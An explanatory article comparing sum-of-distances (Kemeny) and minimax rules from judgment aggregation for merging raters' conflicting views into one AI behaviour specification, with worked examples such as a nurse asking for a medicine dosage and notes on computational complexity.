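# Sum-of-distances and minimax rules for merging conflicting judgments into one AI behaviour specification

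## What does it mean to merge conflicting judgments into one specification?

A behaviour specification is a written list of clauses stating what an AI system may or must do. AI developers write these documents, then train and test their models against them. A developer who asks paid annotators, medical experts or members of the public what the specification should contain will find that they disagree, but still needs a single document. Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine many people's yes-or-no judgments into one collective set. It belongs to social choice theory, which also studies voting, and two of its rules can lead to quite different specifications. Under the sum rule, the developer picks the specification with the least total disagreement, added up over everyone who gave a judgment. Under the minimax rule, the developer picks the specification that minimises the disagreement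 of whoever disagrees with it most.

### What a specification contains

OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), it has a fairly small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and users and developers building on the model can override only the defaults. A hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb. The policy against abuse has lower authority, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses the text in training. Anthropic may add narrower guidelines on matters such as medical advice or cybersecurity requests, but these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

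OpenAI revises its behaviour specification every few months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section on respecting users' real-world ties in October 2025, principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and clearer guidance on false premises in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI regrouped the document around five values and changed some defaults. For each change, somebody decided to add or remove a clause, and somebody else may well have wanted the opposite.

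Real specifications contain more than a list of clauses. The Model Spec also has worked examples and rubrics for grey areas, and OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. The theory of merging covers the part that can be written as clauses for people to accept or reject. This includes a lot, because a question of degree can often be split into several clauses, such as whether the model may use profanity when the user asks for it and whether it may when the user has not.

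### Why the judgments conflict

Part of the conflict is about values. OpenAI argues that models often face situations with no single morally correct answer that everyone would accept, and that a more intelligent model would not remove the problem, because intelligence alone is not enough to decide which trade-off to make.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the wording. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of a principle rather than mistakes. One was over whether a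 response that deliberately gives only some of the facts breaks the principle of being factual. The evaluators were 2025 AI models judging responses against a finished text, so the 0.42 is only weak evidence of how much people would disagree about the clauses themselves.

The evidence for people is thinner still. In *SpecEval* (2025), three annotators labelled each of 60 responses as compliant or not with a single statement of the Model Spec. Agreement looked low on Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of the measure, which the researchers attributed to most of the responses being compliant. This explanation is plausible. Suppose two annotators each mark 95% of responses as compliant. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of responses. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A low kappa on such data is therefore weak evidence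 that the annotators disagreed substantially.

Some disagreement also goes away when people talk. OpenAI reports that people inside the company can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough. A merging rule is for the disagreement that remains.

### Clauses, judgments and distance

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of input that people can give a developer. They can compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model on many such picks. Or they can supply the principles that the model should follow. Merged rankings of outputs can run in a circle, when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, while merged judgments on principles can produce a text that contradicts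 itself. When applied to a written specification, the sum rule and the minimax rule merge judgments on its clauses.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that applies to specifications with little more than a change of vocabulary. It starts with a numbered list of clauses. A rater is anyone whose judgment on them counts. Each rater accepts (1) or rejects (0) each clause, so a judgment is a string of digits. With three clauses, 100 means that the rater accepts clause one and rejects the other two. The profile lists every rater's judgment, so if six raters hold the same view, their string appears six times.

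Three clauses allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, and fifty clauses allow more than a million billion. Many of these strings usually make no sense, because the clauses are logically linked. A specification is feasible if it respects all the links. For example, Anthropic's proviso about its narrower guidelines excludes every combination in which a guideline contradicts the constitution. The standard model also requires each rater's own judgment to be feasible.

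It also assumes that everyone accepts the links between the items. Where they do not, the developer can ask the raters to judge the links as well. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, do this by adding a variable whose value determines which constraint holds and treating it as another item to be judged.

Raters are also not allowed to abstain, and this restriction is harder to lift than it looks because a missing answer can have different causes. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must report whether it heard a sound. It may have no answer because the noise was exactly at its threshold or because its microphone is broken, and only the first is useful information. Similarly, a rater may leave a blank after an hour of undecided thought or after skipping the page, and the developer would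 want to treat these cases differently.

An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns at least one feasible specification. It may return several, because ties are unavoidable. If two raters disagree about a single clause, for example, the profile contains no reason to favour either side. Slavkovik calls a rule resolute if it always returns exactly one result, and most of the specific rules in the field are not resolute. A developer can publish only one specification, so it needs a way to break ties. Dietrich and List mention a fixed criterion, which favours some results in advance, and a lottery, which leaves the outcome to chance.

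Both rules also need a number for how far a rater is from a specification. The usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of clauses on which two strings differ. To compute it by hand, go through the strings position by position and add 1 for every mismatch. For 100 and 111:

H(100, 111) = |1 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |0 − 1| = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2

Botan and colleagues treat this number as a measure of dissatisfaction, so a rater prefers whichever of two specifications is closer to their own judgment. This makes the strong but convenient assumption that every clause has the same weight, so that losing on profanity dissatisfies a rater as much as losing on medical advice.

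### A majority that contradicts itself

The obvious way to merge judgments is to vote on each clause. This produces the majority specification, which accepts exactly the clauses that more than half of the raters accept. Even with only three raters and three clauses, this specification can be inconsistent.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that she is a nurse and asks for the dosage of a medicine. The clauses are:

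- p: the assistant believes a user's stated profession.
- q: the assistant may give dosages to professionals.
- r: the assistant gives this user the dosage.

The link is that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. The assistant gives her the dosage if it believes that she is a nurse and that nurses may have dosages, and otherwise withholds it. This leaves four feasible specifications out of eight: 111, 100, 010 and 000.

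| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rater A would believe the nurse and give her the dosage. Rater B would also believe her but thinks a chat assistant should not give dosages even to professionals. Rater C would let professionals have dosages but would not accept an unverified claim to be one. Each position is coherent, and any two differ on exactly two clauses.

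The vote gives 110, because two in three raters accept p, two in three accept q, and two in three reject r. A developer who wrote this into the specification would tell the assistant to believe the nurse, to accept that nurses are allowed to have dosages, and to refuse her the dosage. No rater holds this combination of views, and no assistant could follow all three instructions.

Slavkovik traces the interest in this pattern to legal scholars who studied courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, another finds only a contract, and a third finds no contract but thinks the conduct would have breached one. The strings are again 111, 100 and 010, and the case is known as the doctrinal paradox. The same problem arises with numerical estimates. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output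 per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates of output per worker and number of workers are 106 thousand euros and 26 million, which give a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. A specification with interlocking numerical limits could fail in the same way.

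Lawyers have two ways to fix this. A court can vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. In the nurse's case p and q pass, r follows, and the specification is 111, so the assistant gives the dosage although two of the three raters did not want that. Or the court can vote only on the conclusion, in which case r fails and p and q remain undecided. Slavkovik grants that this second method may be enough in law, where the parties mainly need a verdict, but finds it unacceptable as a general method. An AI assistant would need the missing judgments, because the next user might be a pharmacist with a different question, and the assistant would have to know whether to believe him. Both methods also require somebody to sort the clauses into premises and conclusions beforehand, which can't be done from the clauses alone.

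The alternative is to remove the infeasible specifications and compare the remaining ones as wholes, instead of voting on each clause separately. This excludes the specification 110. The number of candidates can double with every added clause, so this method can require a lot of computation, which Slavkovik considers a strong shortcoming of the field.

### Nine against one

Merging judgments can be difficult even when the clauses have no logical links between them. Suppose four clauses cover whether the assistant may write political persuasion on request, use profanity on request, give frank medical opinions, and give drug harm-reduction advice (advice that lowers the danger for people who are going to take drugs anyway). Raters mark each clause 1 if the assistant may do the thing and 0 if it may not. The clauses are not linked, so all sixteen combinations are feasible. Of ten raters, nine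 judge 1111 and one judges 0000.

The majority specification, 1111, is consistent and wins every clause by nine votes to one. The tenth rater disagrees with it on every clause and so is at distance 4, the largest distance that four clauses allow. One can reasonably accept this result, since votes are rarely clearer, but Botan and colleagues are less comfortable with the general pattern. They describe a student union that is buying paintings for its office. If most members love pop art and the president simply follows them, the few with other tastes will detest the office, so the president might do better to make sure that nobody is strongly dissatisfied. A developer with one model for all its users is in a similar position, but its decision is harder because the tenth rater may represent a tenth of the public or may just have misread the form.

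Both rules use the Hamming distance between a specification and each rater's judgments. The sum rule, also known as the median, Kemeny or prototype rule, selects the feasible specification with the smallest total distance to all the raters' judgments. The minimax rule, which Botan and colleagues call MaxHam, selects the feasible specification that minimises the distance to the rater who disagrees with it most.

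## How does the sum rule choose a specification?

The sum rule minimises total distance. If the n raters' judgments are J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ, the total distance of a specification S is

D(S) = H(S, J₁) + H(S, J₂) + … + H(S, Jₙ)

where H is the Hamming distance. The rule returns every feasible specification for which D(S) is as small as possible.

### Counting overruled raters

There is a quicker way to get the same total. Imagine a grid with a row for each rater, a column for each clause, and a mark wherever the rater disagrees with S. Counting the marks along each row gives the raters' distances. Counting them down each column gives the number of raters whom S overrules on each clause. The grid contains the same number of marks either way, so for m clauses

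D(S) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ

where v₁ is the number of raters overruled on clause one, and so on.

Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, define the rule by agreement instead. For each specification, they count the raters who agree with it on each clause, add up the counts, and select the specifications with the highest total. Each rater either agrees or disagrees on each clause, so total agreement and total distance always add up to n × m, and both definitions select the same specifications.

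In the example of nine raters against one, accepting a clause overrules one rater and rejecting it overrules nine. The specification 1111 has a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each rejected clause adds 8, so 1110 has a total of 12 and 0000 a total of 36. The sum rule selects 1111. All of its distance falls on the tenth rater, but the total would also be 4, and the rule would rank it the same, if four raters had each lost one clause.

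These four clauses have no links, so the developer can settle each one separately. Siding with the majority always overrules the fewest raters, and the sum rule then gives the same result as a vote on each clause. The nurse's case is different because the links exclude the majority specification, 110:

| Specification | Overruled on p | Overruled on q | Overruled on r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
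| 111 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 000 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 110 (infeasible) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Three specifications tie at 4, and only 000 loses.

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes a well-known way of rewriting the total for rankings, which also works for clauses. A specification's total equals the total that the majority specification would have, here 3, plus the majority's margin on each clause where the specification goes against the majority. The margin is the number of raters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. In the nurse's case, every margin is 2 − 1 = 1. Specifications 111, 100 and 010 each overturn one majority, and 000 overturns two. The sum rule thus chooses which majorities to overturn by making their total margin as small as possible.

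This can mean overturning a large majority to save two smaller ones. In an example that Lang and colleagues use throughout their paper, seventeen raters judge five clauses, labelled A to E here:

| Clause | Accept | Reject | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The links require any specification that accepts C together with A or B to accept D as well. The majorities accept A, B and C but reject D, so the specification must go against at least one majority. Compared with following every majority, accepting D adds 5 to the sum of distances, rejecting C adds 9, and rejecting both A and B adds 3 + 3 = 6. The sum rule therefore accepts D, although 11 of the 17 raters reject it and only 10 accept each of A and B.

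### What a tie leaves to the drafter

The three tied specifications in the nurse's case are the raters' own three judgments. The assistant gives her the dosage only under 111. It withholds the dosage under both 100 and 010, but under 010 it could still give dosages to professionals whose credentials a hospital had already checked. The sum rule excludes only 000, so someone drafting the specification still doesn't know which of the three to write.

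They also can't break the tie by taking a majority vote among the tied specifications on each clause. Two of the three accept p, two accept q and two reject r, which gives 110 again.

One more rater would usually break the tie. If a fourth rater also judges 100, its total stays at 4, while the totals for 111 and 010 rise to 6. A fourth rater who judged 111 or 010 would likewise make that specification the winner. A large panel can be just as sensitive. If 300 raters divide equally among the three judgments, each of the three specifications has a total of 400, and the 301st rater can decide what the assistant tells the nurse. A developer using the sum rule should therefore publish the runner-up's total along with the winner's, and say how it broke any tie.

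### The rule's names and origins

According to Peters, Kemeny introduced the rule in 1959 to merge rankings. A ranking is a specification whose clauses have the form "A is above B" and whose links exclude circles. The Hamming distance between two rankings is then the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, known as the Kendall tau distance. If three raters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, the majorities form a circle, which is the counterpart of the contradictory 110. Each of the raters' rankings has a total distance of 4 and the other three possible rankings have 5, the same pattern as in the nurse's case. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, credits Young and Levenglick with the classic axiomatic characterisation of Kemeny's rule, a list of properties that together single it out.

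A numerical example shows where the name "median rule" comes from. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 90. The median, 20, has the smallest total distance to their estimates, 10 + 0 + 70 = 80. The average, 40, has a total distance of 100. As Dietrich and List note, the average minimises the total squared distance instead. On a yes-or-no clause, the median of the raters' 0s and 1s is the majority's answer.

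Judgment aggregation researchers arrived at the rule several times. Lang and colleagues list "prototype", "maximum weighted agenda rule", "simple scoring rule" and "distance-based procedure" as other names for it. They credit variants to Pigozzi and to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, who worked on belief merging, the problem of combining several bodies of information, such as databases, into one consistent whole. In that field, an operator that minimises the sum of distances is a majority operator. An input database may leave some questions open, in which case its distance to a candidate result is the distance from the candidate to the nearest complete set of answers that fits the database.

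### What a consistent rule has to give up

The sum rule avoids contradictions by comparing whole specifications, which means that it no longer decides each clause on its own. Dietrich and List prove that a rule has to make some sacrifice of this kind. They state six conditions that one might want a rule to meet:

| Condition | Requirement | Majority vote on each clause | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
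| Universality | The rule works for any profile of feasible judgments | Yes | Yes |
| Collective rationality | The result is feasible | No | Yes |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which rater holds which judgment | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise neutrality | If raters form two camps behind two specifications and one camp wins, it would also win if the camps swapped specifications | Yes | Yes |
| Issuewise independence | The result on a clause depends only on the raters' judgments on that clause | Yes | No |
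| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a rater adopts the winning specification as their own judgment, it still wins | Yes | Yes |

They prove that no rule meets all six when the problem is "non-simple", meaning that it contains a contradiction among three or more clauses that disappears when any one of them is dropped. The nurse's case qualifies because accepting p and q while rejecting r is a contradiction, but any two of these three judgments are consistent. Most specifications with conditional clauses will probably qualify too, since "do this if both of these things are true" is enough to create such a contradiction.

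Dietrich and List regard the first four conditions as hard to drop because they are plausible and undemanding. This seems right for collective rationality, since an assistant cannot follow contradictory instructions. The case for anonymity and neutrality is weaker for an AI system. A developer might reasonably give doctors more votes on medical clauses, or require more than a bare majority to remove a safety rule. Neutrality also depends on how the developer breaks ties, since a rule that always favours the existing specification gives one side an advantage when the raters split evenly.

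Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the raters say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15. If one of the raters who said 10 then switches to 15, the average rises above 15. The sum rule satisfies reinforcement monotonicity. When a rater switches to the winning specification, that specification's total falls by its distance from the rater's old judgment. No other specification's total can fall by more, because the direct distance between two judgments is never greater than the distance through a third.

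The sum rule gives up the remaining condition, issuewise independence. Suppose seven raters judge the nurse's case. Three judge 111, two judge 100 and two judge 010. The total for 111 is 4 × 2 = 8, and the totals for 100 and 010 are both 10, so the assistant gives her the dosage, although four of the seven raters would withhold it. If the two raters who judged 010 change to 100, nobody has changed their mind about r, but 100 now wins with a total of 6 and the assistant withholds the dosage.

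Here r has flipped without anyone changing their view of it, which one can find objectionable. Dietrich and List reasonably reply that if the answer to one question follows from the answers to two others, the raters' views on those two are surely relevant to it. In the first group, five of seven raters believed the nurse and five of seven thought professionals could have dosages, which is a fair argument for giving her one. In the second group, four of seven reject dosages for professionals, so that argument no longer holds. The more practical problem with giving up independence is that raters can sometimes get their way on one clause by misreporting their views on others.

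Dietrich and List conclude that "the median method, though imperfect, performs reasonably well". Their method takes the median on each issue separately, which for yes-or-no clauses is the majority vote that produced 110, so their conclusion does not endorse the sum rule, despite the shared name. They like the method because raters cannot manipulate it and because a few extreme answers do not move it. They illustrate the second advantage with Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, and a few guesses of a million pounds would not have changed the median. Their main reservation is that the collective answers can contradict one another.

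They suggest two ways to avoid the contradictions. One is to decide only the premises, as the courts do, and let the rest follow. The other is to use the method only when the raters' judgments are "comonotonic". For yes-or-no clauses, this means the developer can line the raters up from strictest to most permissive, with each rater accepting everything the stricter ones accept. With an odd number of raters, the middle rater is then in the majority on every clause. That rater's judgment is feasible, and the sum rule would also select it.

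A disagreement purely about how permissive the assistant should be might look like this. The nurse's case does not, because one rater accepts p but not q and another accepts q but not p. A developer can't count on judgments lining up, and if it needs a coherent specification from any profile, giving up independence seems the smallest available sacrifice.

### How hard the rule is to compute

Without links, a developer only has to count the answers and side with the majority on each clause. With 1,000 raters and 200 clauses, that means counting 200,000 answers. Links make the computation harder because correcting one contradiction can create another, and no known method is fast in every case.

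Computer scientists describe this difficulty with complexity classes. A problem is in the class NP if anyone shown a solution can check it quickly. Deciding whether any feasible specification has a total distance of at most 50 is in NP, because a single example proves that one does. For linked clauses, the problem is also NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

Finding the winner is harder still, because finding a specification with a low total does not prove that no other has a lower one. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that the problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could send one batch of NP questions, all written in advance, to an imaginary device that always answers correctly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether some winning specification contains a particular clause.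 With ten raters and four clauses, every total lies between 0 and 40. The computer sends one list of questions about whether any feasible specification has a total of at most 0, at most 1, and so on up to 40. In the same batch, it sends a second list with the same questions about only the feasible specifications that contain the clause. If the first "yes" comes at the same number in both lists, the clause is in a winning specification.

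Finding the lowest total can be hard even with a small panel. With two raters it is easy, because either rater's own judgment has the lowest possible total. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues asked whether the problem was hard for three rankings, and the question stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved that it is NP-complete. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Peters simplified it. Madarasi independently proved the same result and showed that it holds even when the three raters split two to one on every pair of options.

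Strong agreement among raters can prevent contradictions. Madarasi notes that if more than two thirds of the raters agree on the order of every pair, the majorities form a ranking, which is the only one Kemeny's rule selects. The same reasoning applies to a specification if every possible contradiction involves at most three clauses. If fewer than a third of the raters dissent from each of three majority judgments, at least one rater accepts all three. That rater's judgment is feasible, so the three can't contradict each other. In the nurse's case, the majorities are exactly two thirds, just short of the size needed.

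These are worst-case results, and computing the rules has turned out to be easier in practice. *Answer Set Programming for Judgment Aggregation* introduced a general program for computing such rules when no implementation existed. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, then used maximum satisfiability solvers. These solvers satisfy all the constraints that must hold and minimise the total penalty for breaking the others. For the sum rule, the links must hold, and the penalty for going against a majority is that majority's margin.

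Conati and colleagues tested this on 405 real sets of rankings, none of which had an option that beat every other by majority vote. With a limit of 30 minutes per set, their program solved 385 (95.1%), most within two seconds, while the earlier program solved 37. On random rankings by 1,000 voters, the new method solved problems with up to 80 options, or 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 linked clauses. Adding voters would not have made the problems larger, because it changes only the penalties. The results might not carry over exactly to behaviour specifications, where the links between clauses may be less regular than in a ranking, but few developers would ask people to judge as many as 3,160 clauses.

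## How does the minimax rule choose a specification?

The minimax rule uses the same distances as the sum rule, but takes the largest instead of adding them up. The worst distance of a specification S is

W(S) = max{H(S, J₁), H(S, J₂), …, H(S, Jₙ)}

and the rule returns every feasible specification for which W(S) is as small as possible.

In the nurse's case, 000 differs from rater A's judgment on all three clauses, so its worst distance is 3. Each of 111, 100 and 010 is one rater's judgment and differs from each of the other two on two clauses, so its worst distance is 2. The minimax rule returns these three, as the sum rule did.

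### The smallest ball

The ball of radius d around a specification contains every string that differs from it on at most d clauses. The minimax rule chooses a feasible specification whose ball contains all the raters' judgments at the smallest possible radius. With three clauses, the eight possible strings are the corners of a cube, and the distance between two strings is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. In the nurse's case, a ball of radius 1 around 110 contains all three judgments, but 110 is infeasible. A ball around any feasible specification needs a radius of at least 2 to contain them all.

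Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007), in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*, describe the same cube from the voters' point of view. Each voter starts at the corner that matches their own ballot and walks along the edges, giving way on one clause with each step. If everyone walks at the same speed, the minimax outcome is the first corner they can all reach. With ballots 100, 110 and 101, that corner is 100, which everyone can reach within one step.

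The distance between two raters also sets a lower limit on the worst distance. If two raters differ on D clauses, any specification disagrees with at least one of them on each of those clauses. Its distances from the two raters therefore add up to at least D, so the larger is at least D/2. For example, if two raters differ on 80 clauses, no specification can have a worst distance below 40.

### Two permissions out of four

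In the example of nine raters against one, a specification's distances depend only on how many of the four clauses it accepts:

| Clauses accepted | Distance from each of the nine | Distance from the tenth | Worst distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 36 |

The six specifications that accept exactly two clauses (1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011) have the smallest worst distance, which is 2. Each has a total distance of 20, five times that of 1111, which the sum rule selects.

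Two of the six, 1100 and 0011, disagree on every clause. The first allows the assistant to write political persuasion and use profanity, but not to give frank medical opinions or drug harm-reduction advice. The second does the reverse. These would be very different products, but the raters' judgments give no reason to prefer either, because each rater takes the same view of all four clauses. Brams and colleagues show that this can happen with only two voters and two candidates. If the ballots are 00 and 11, the minimax rule returns 01 and 10.

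None of the ten raters proposed any of the six specifications. In *Logic Based Merging*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) discuss when such a result is acceptable. They argue that when several doctors propose different treatments for a patient, it is better to choose one than to blend them. Blending the four permissions seems harmless, since an assistant that swears on request but won't write propaganda is coherent. Blending would be worse for clauses that only work together, such as permission to discuss overdoses and a duty to mention emergency services. The rule can adopt one without the other unless the developer has written the connection into the links.

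### Which judgments count, and how often

The table would look the same, apart from the totals, if 999 raters had judged 1111 and one had judged 0000. A rater who repeats an existing judgment adds a distance that is already on the list, so the maximum doesn't change. Botan and colleagues similarly note that an egalitarian rule's compromise between two people who disagree stays the same however many supporters join either side. In the nurse's case, the 301st rater could decide the result under the sum rule, but would change nothing under the minimax rule by repeating one of the three judgments.

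A single rater with a new judgment can change which specification the minimax rule chooses. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (2016) treats this as a defect. In its example, the last of 1,000 ballots raises one committee's worst distance to 4, so the rule elects another committee whose worst distance is 2. In general, a new rater affects the result only if their judgment is farther from at least one winning specification than that specification's current worst distance.

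This makes the minimax result depend on the size of the panel. Suppose one person in a thousand judges 0000 and everyone else judges 1111. A random panel of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If one is included, the minimax rule returns the six half-permissive specifications instead of 1111. A larger sample makes the sum rule's result more stable, but it also brings in more unusual views, each of which can change the minimax result. The minimax rule therefore seems better suited to a panel with one seat for each stakeholder group, where someone has already decided which views should count, than to a random sample of the public.

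When the list of clauses is long, few raters will hold exactly the same judgment. Brams and colleagues analyse a 2003 election in which 161 members of the Game Theory Society could approve any number of 24 candidates, and only two cast identical ballots. Under the minimax rule, near-duplicate judgments have little more effect than exact duplicates. If nine raters hold slightly different permissive judgments and a tenth rejects almost everything, the minimax result will still be roughly halfway between the nine and the tenth.

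### Breaking ties by the second-largest distance

The leximax-distance rule refines the minimax rule. It lists each feasible specification's distances to all the raters from largest to smallest. It then compares two specifications at the first position where their lists differ and ranks the one with the smaller distance there higher.

Suppose the developer can only offer the four permissions as a package, so that 1111 and 0000 are the only feasible specifications. Each has a worst distance of 4, and the minimax rule returns both, despite the nine votes to one. The lists are:

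- 1111: 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
- 0000: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0

They differ at the second position, where 0 is smaller than 4, so the leximax-distance rule returns only 1111. The number of raters matters here only because the worst distances are equal.

In a second example, three raters judge six independent clauses as 000000, 111111 and 111000. The first two are opposites, so the worst distance is at least 3, and only a specification that accepts exactly three clauses can achieve it. There are 20 of these, and the third rater's judgment divides them as follows:

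| Clauses accepted | Number of specifications | Distance from 000000 | Distance from 111111 | Distance from 111000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two of the first three, one of the last three | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One of the first three, two of the last three | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The last three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The minimax rule returns the ten specifications in the first two rows. The leximax-distance rule returns only 111000, because its list is 3, 3, 0 and the other nine have 3, 3, 2.

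Those nine are worse than 111000 for the third rater and no better for anyone else, so a developer seems to have little reason to publish one of them. The leximax-distance rule never returns a specification with this fault, because if one specification is closer than another to some raters and further from none, its list comes first. A developer who likes the minimax rule should therefore use the leximax-distance version, since its worst distance is never larger.

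It still leaves many ties. In the original nine-against-one example, each of the six specifications has a list of ten 2s. In the nurse's case, all three lists are 2, 2, 0. The number of ties can also grow quickly with the number of clauses. If two raters disagree on all of 20 independent clauses, 184,756 specifications are halfway between them. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* includes an election in which all 45 possible committees tie at a worst distance of 4. The developer then needs another way to choose among the tied options, and that choice may affect users more than the rule did.

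### Origins in belief merging and committee elections

Belief-merging researchers distinguish two families of operators. According to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, majority operators are designed to satisfy the group as a whole, while arbitration operators are designed to satisfy each individual as far as possible. Under a majority operator, any subgroup's view prevails if enough copies of the subgroup are added. Revesz and others studied operators that combine Hamming distances by taking either their sum or their maximum. Konieczny and Pino Pérez later proposed GMax, the leximax-distance rule.

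They had a technical reason for preferring GMax to the plain maximum, called Max. Max does not satisfy all nine of their basic postulates for merging. Two of the postulates together require that if two subgroups, merged separately, have some results in common, the whole group should get exactly those results. In the six-clause example, merging the two opposite raters gives all 20 specifications with three clauses. The third rater's choice, 111000, is one of the 20, so it should be the only result for the whole group. GMax returns only 111000, but Max also returns the nine inferior specifications.

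Their main example is a meeting of four co-owners of a block of flats, who must decide whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court or a car park. Building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind about the rent. The third wants to build nothing and keep the rent down. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent rise, which is impossible. The sum rule builds everything and raises the rent, with a total distance of 5. GMax builds either the tennis court or the car park and leaves the rent alone. Under Max, five outcomes tie with a worst distance of 2, and in two of them the rent goes up even though the owners build only one thing.

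In committee elections, the rule is known as minimax approval voting. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the ballots serve as the judgments. Botan and colleagues' MaxHam generalises this by allowing logical links between the items. They show that MaxHam satisfies a property they call maximin.

Brams and colleagues' 2007 paper uses a different version of the rule, which multiplies each distance by a weight because they thought extreme voters should have less influence. A ballot's weight is the number of voters who cast it divided by its total distance to all the ballots. With nine raters against one, the judgment 1111 has a weight of 9/4 and 0000 has a weight of 1/36, so 1111 counts 81 times as much. The weighted rule returns 1111, the same as the sum rule. When they applied it to the Game Theory Society's election, four of the twelve winners changed, and one of the new winners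 was the candidate with the fewest votes.

Even without weights, the two rules can choose opposite committees when each rule has a single winner. In another example from Brams and colleagues, ten voters each approve a different three of five candidates, and an eleventh approves none. Six of the eleven voters approve each candidate, so the sum rule elects all five. The minimax rule elects nobody. The full committee is at distance 2 from each of the ten voters and 5 from the eleventh, while the empty committee is at distance 3 from each of the ten and 0 from the eleventh. Brams and colleagues think the empty committee represents all the voters better, but concede that it may be preferable to satisfy the large majority when the dissatisfied voter is so isolated. Their concession seems right for a behaviour specification, where the empty committee would forbid the assistant from doing five things,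 each of which most raters wanted it to do.

Lang and colleagues' taxonomy includes a rule called LEXIMAX, which is easy to confuse with the leximax-distance rule but doesn't use distances to individual raters. As Slavkovik explains, LEXIMAX counts how many raters support each answer on each clause. It selects the feasible specification that keeps the most answers with the greatest support, and breaks ties by comparing answers at each lower level of support in turn. With nine raters against one, LEXIMAX returns 1111, while the leximax-distance rule returns six specifications, none of which is 1111. On Lang and colleagues' profile of seventeen raters, both rules accept clauses C and E and reject the rest, so a developer who had programmed the wrong one might not notice from a single test.

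### How hard the rule is to compute

Even without links, the minimax rule can't settle each clause by counting answers, as the sum rule can, because the best decision on one clause depends on how many other clauses are decided against each rater. Computer scientists call this problem Closest String: given several strings of equal length, find a string whose largest Hamming distance to any of them is as small as possible. *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues, 2016) describes Closest String as a classical NP-complete problem, and LeGrand proved that minimax approval voting is also NP-complete. Botan and colleagues report that when there are links, the minimax rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the same class as the sum rule.

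Using any one rater's judgment as the specification gives an approximation that takes very little computation. Its worst distance is at most twice the best possible. Suppose the best specification S has a worst distance of d. Every rater's judgment, including the chosen one, is then within d of S. Changing the chosen judgment into S and then into any other rater's judgment therefore takes at most d + d = 2d changes, and the direct distance can't be longer. The method also works when there are links, because each rater's judgment is feasible.

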